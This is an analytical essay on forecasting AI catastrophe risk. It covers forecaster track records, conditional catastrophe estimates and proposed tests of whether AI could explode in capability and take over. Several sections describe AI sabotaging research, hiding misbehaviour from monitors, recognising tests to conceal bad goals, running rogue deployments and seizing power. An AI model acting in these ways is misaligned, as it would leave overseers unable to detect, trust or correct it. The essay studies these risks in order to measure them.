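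The arithmetic of updating beliefs makes larger effects rare. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 20% and Ben at 1%, and both think a dangerous demonstration has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, Anna goes to 30% and Ben to 1.9%. If it doesn't, Anna goes to 10% and Ben to 0.1%. The gap between them becomes either 28.1 or 9.9 points, and the average is 19, the same as before. Evidence can narrow the gap on average only if Anna and Ben disagree about what the evidence will be. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future but disagreed about extinction.

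The groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of power-seeking or to new lethal technologies. The concerned participants cared more about results in alignment research. An experiment that resolves one group's main question may therefore not change the other group's views.

METR's work inside AI companies in early 2026 tested part of the METR crux. It found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't keep it running against a serious effort to stop it. This finding comes closer to meeting the sceptics' condition for changing their minds than anything available in 2023, but still falls short.

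A reader comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that the concerned group may rely on long theoretical arguments because they have to explain why the future will break with historical precedent. Another commenter agrees that this is probably why, but replies that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people chosen for their record of good predictions. Both points are reasonable, and these forecasters' record on AI so far helps somewhat in weighing them.

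### How have forecasters done on AI?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to several global threats. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI later made on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

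Later forecasts were also too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a commenter points out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast by solving five of them.

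The tournament data don't support the conclusion that the superforecasters are also underestimating the danger. Across all the resolved questions, they were about as accurate as the experts, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to their views on extinction. Both groups were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This suggests that trend lines deserve more weight than opinions in predicting next year's AI, though it is little help in predicting the next century.

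### What the 2026 panel expects

The panel's survey of May and June 2026 directly addressed how much the pace of progress matters. Panel members estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
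|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On these figures, slow progress removes most of the risk this century, but a 2% chance of a disaster that kills at least 800 million people remains. That is at least 16 million expected deaths, enough to justify fairly expensive precautions.

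The fivefold difference doesn't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that people who ask "if" questions usually want to know what a change would cause, which a conditional forecast doesn't show. Rapid progress may coincide with lax governments and careless companies, and slowing the technology wouldn't fix either. The scenarios also differ in how capable AI is by 2030, so the comparison mixes the effect of speed with the effect of reaching a dangerous level at all.

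### Feasibility: work that no program can grade

AI has achieved remarkable results in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Continued improvement at work without such a check would be better evidence that superintelligence is possible. Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Narayanan and Kapoor also think skilled people may already be close to the limit that chance places on forecasting accuracy. If they are right, AI should level off near the best human forecasters, but if human skill is well below that limit, AI should clearly surpass them.

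So far AI has caught up with human forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals' lead shrank from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The last two leads are too small to distinguish from luck, though four professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

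If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots should improve quickly and then stop at the human level. Two seasons near parity fit that view, but we would also see them if the bots were about to overtake humans. Several more seasons should be enough to tell which is happening. If the bots are still level with humans in 2028 despite much better underlying models, chance probably sets a low ceiling on this kind of work.

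Even if AI clearly won at forecasting, it would still face harder tests, such as the "what if" questions that largely make up policy and strategy. Developers can train a bot on a past event by showing it only earlier news and having it predict the outcome, which nobody can do with a human who remembers the event. They can't train a bot this way on most "what if" questions, because the conditions never come about. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI was significantly worse at these questions about a year ago, and that the institute expects a better measurement within months.

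Another gap is research judgement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that current tests of AI research mostly cover software engineering, and ask for tests of how well AI generates and chooses ideas. In one early experiment, AI systems sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which of two research ideas would score better. AI did badly on METR's November tests of judgement, which would be much more informative if METR repeated them on each new generation of models.

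### Pace: is research speeding up, or only spending?

To test whether AI progress is speeding up further AI progress, we have to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets. One of the 14 indicators that Chan and colleagues propose comes close to doing this by tracking how much less compute a model needs each year to reach a fixed score. If a score took 100 units of compute last year and takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled.

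With a constant supply of chips, a strengthening feedback loop should make the yearly improvement grow, for example from twofold to threefold to fivefold. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add research labour, it should shrink. A single yearly rate, such as Genewein and colleagues' estimate for the falling cost of a fixed task, can't distinguish these cases. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how they divide their compute among research activities. Without that record, a company that buys more chips for experiments could look as though its AI had become a better researcher.

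A controlled trial would give a cleaner result by having teams of people, teams of people with AI, and AI systems alone attempt the same research tasks. If the mixed teams did best, people would still be adding something. If AI alone did best, human review would have become a delay that companies had a reason to remove. Such trials are expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the human participants differ.

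Ord recommends that governments consider requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. The more familiar doubling time isn't a substitute, because it can shrink while the length of each round of improvement stays the same. Suppose three successive rounds take six months each and multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. An outsider who saw only those doubling times might conclude that the loop was getting faster. Release dates don't show the length of a round either, because companies sometimes hold back finished models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

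Long research tasks are a more visible test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by the institute's figures, less than the 4 hours Naam gives. If that task length doubles every four months, it would pass eight hours in late 2026 and a 40-hour working week in the second half of 2027.

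Records of real research may be better evidence than benchmarks, though. OpenAI's records imply an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes, which hardly changed between March and October. If such records showed that agents could finish week-long projects unaided, that would be a strong sign that the loop no longer depends on people. If agents still fail at most of those projects at the end of 2027, Naam's view that the loop is too weak for an explosion will seem much more plausible than the naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year.

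### Goals: does misbehaviour fall as models improve?

Optimists expect more capable models to misbehave less, because such models understand instructions better and developers learn from failures. People who accept the Goals premise also expect obvious failures to become rarer, but predict that hidden ones will persist or grow. A fall in known incidents would therefore fit both views. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, while Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 as low-risk.

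Chan and colleagues propose that companies count *subversion incidents*, in which AI sabotages real research or hides its own misbehaviour. For the count to be useful, companies have to adjust it for the amount of work the agents did and for the incidents that nobody caught. They can estimate the number of uncaught incidents by *oversight red-teaming*, in which they instruct an AI to sabotage work in a realistic test environment and record how often the monitors notice.

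Suppose monitors catch 40 sabotage incidents per million tasks in one year, and tests suggest that they catch 80% of all incidents. The true rate is then about 50 per million. If monitors also catch 40 per million from the next model, but catch only 40% of its sabotage in tests, the true rate has doubled to about 100 even though the count hasn't changed. These estimates are imperfect because models in the tests are told to sabotage, which may be easier to notice than sabotage a model chooses for itself.

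*Evaluation awareness* weakens ordinary tests of behaviour. Chan and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model hides bad goals, that a well-behaved model always passes the test, and that a hiding model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is hiding bad goals only to 19%. If testers could disguise the test so that a hiding model passed only 30% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to 7%. Repeating the recognisable test a thousand times wouldn't help much if the model recognised it every time.

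This is why observations from real work are more useful than another set of artificial dilemmas. Chan and colleagues suggest checking completed AI-written code and analyses for defects, and comparing defect rates by how closely people had reviewed the work. They also want companies to list what AI may do without human approval. If the defect rate and the list both grew, the *oversight gap* (the difference between how much supervision research needs and how much it gets) would probably be growing too. Many defects are honest mistakes, so this evidence measures the danger of trusting AI more directly than it measures the AI's goals.

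### Success: attackers and defenders who both have AI

Tests on simulated networks show how well AI can attack, but not whether it would win against defenders who also have AI. Grace expects defenders to improve along with attackers, while others fear that attackers will have newer systems or that the defenders' own AI will be unreliable.

A contest could separate these possibilities by changing one condition at a time. Defenders would first use the same model as the attackers, then one six months older, and then one that testers have secretly trained to fail at a crucial moment. If defenders with older models usually won, a modest lead in AI would be much less dangerous than many people fear. If they lost even with equal models, that would suggest attack has a lasting advantage. Researchers already run a related exercise, in which one team trains a hidden objective into a model and another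 tries to find it.

Losses from real crime are an imperfect measure of the same contest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that losses from cyber-enabled crime recorded by the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicts $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But if losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion by then, so losses of $70 billion would not prove that AI had shifted the advantage to attackers. Even runaway losses would support only part of the premise, because defrauding individuals differs greatly from taking over a country.

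### Results that no measurement can give

Ord argues that we can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion by measuring the returns on research over a limited range. Even if every 10% gain in capability so far has made capability rise 12% faster, which would produce an explosion if it continued, the easy ideas could run out after the next tenfold gain. And if each 10% gain has added only 8% to the speed, which is too little for an explosion, the feedback could strengthen later if AI began to improve chip-making as well as software. Ord still counts such measurements as limited evidence, and recommends watching how the returns change and how far generation times can fall.

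In the standard model of the loop, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. When the two are close, a small error in estimating them can change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown. Suppose researchers estimate λ − β at 0.05, with a possible error of 0.2 in either direction, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The tenth doubling could then take anywhere from about two and a half months, if the difference is 0.25, to about two and a half years, if it is −0.15. Existing measures of AI capability are much too noisy to rule out either.

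### Evidence inside the companies

Better data exist, but mostly at the companies with a commercial reason to keep them private. Even when companies publish, the evidence may not support their conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May with access to non-public material.

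METR found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a small sample one answer can noticeably change the result.

A more basic problem was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Perfect survey data wouldn't have fixed that. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no public reports that the model had automated a whole field. The lack of reports is decent evidence about a model with many outside users, but almost no evidence about one that only its developer can use.

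Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive indicators, such as subversion incidents and compute use, to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Outsiders could estimate a few other indicators, such as the number of researchers at each company, from public sources. If research output kept growing while that number fell, machines would probably be doing more of the research.

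Even with more data, it would still be unclear when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such indicators lag behind events and have no clear value at which automation becomes excessive. It proposes auditing people's comprehension of the research as a more definite threshold. The objection about lag is less convincing for tests of research ability, which Chan and colleagues treat as an early sign of automation. But nearly every indicator here lacks a clear threshold, and companies will find it easier to agree on one before any of them has crossed it.

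### When could the answers arrive?

An open attempt by AI to seize power would settle much of the dispute about goals, and a successful attempt would settle the rest, but this most decisive evidence would come too late. A few years without incident would prove very little. The panel's figures for rapid progress are a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. Someone who accepts both figures and sees no catastrophe by 2030 should lower the second only to about 9%.

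Many of the institute's questions won't have answers until 2030. The panel's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will have restricted an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by then, so governments may well have to decide on such restrictions before the forecasters learn who was right. The tests below could produce results sooner if the organisations able to run them start now. The dates are rough estimates that assume new generations of models keep arriving about every six months.

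| Premise | Best test | Who could run it | When it could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Whether AI moves clearly ahead of the best people at forecasting, "what if" questions and choosing research ideas | Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, METR | 2027–2028, after several more seasons |
| Pace | Yearly gains in efficiency, reported with research compute and generation times | AI companies, with outside auditors | Late 2028, after about four rounds |
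| Pace | Real week-long research projects that agents finish unaided 80% of the time | AI companies, METR | Late 2027 if real work catches up with the benchmark trend, otherwise much later |
| Goals | Serious subversion attempts per million real tasks, corrected for those that monitors miss | AI companies, with outside investigators | 2028, after three or four generations of models |
| Success | Contests in which defenders have equal, older or sabotaged AI | AISI and other government testers | Within a year for a first result, then again for each new generation |
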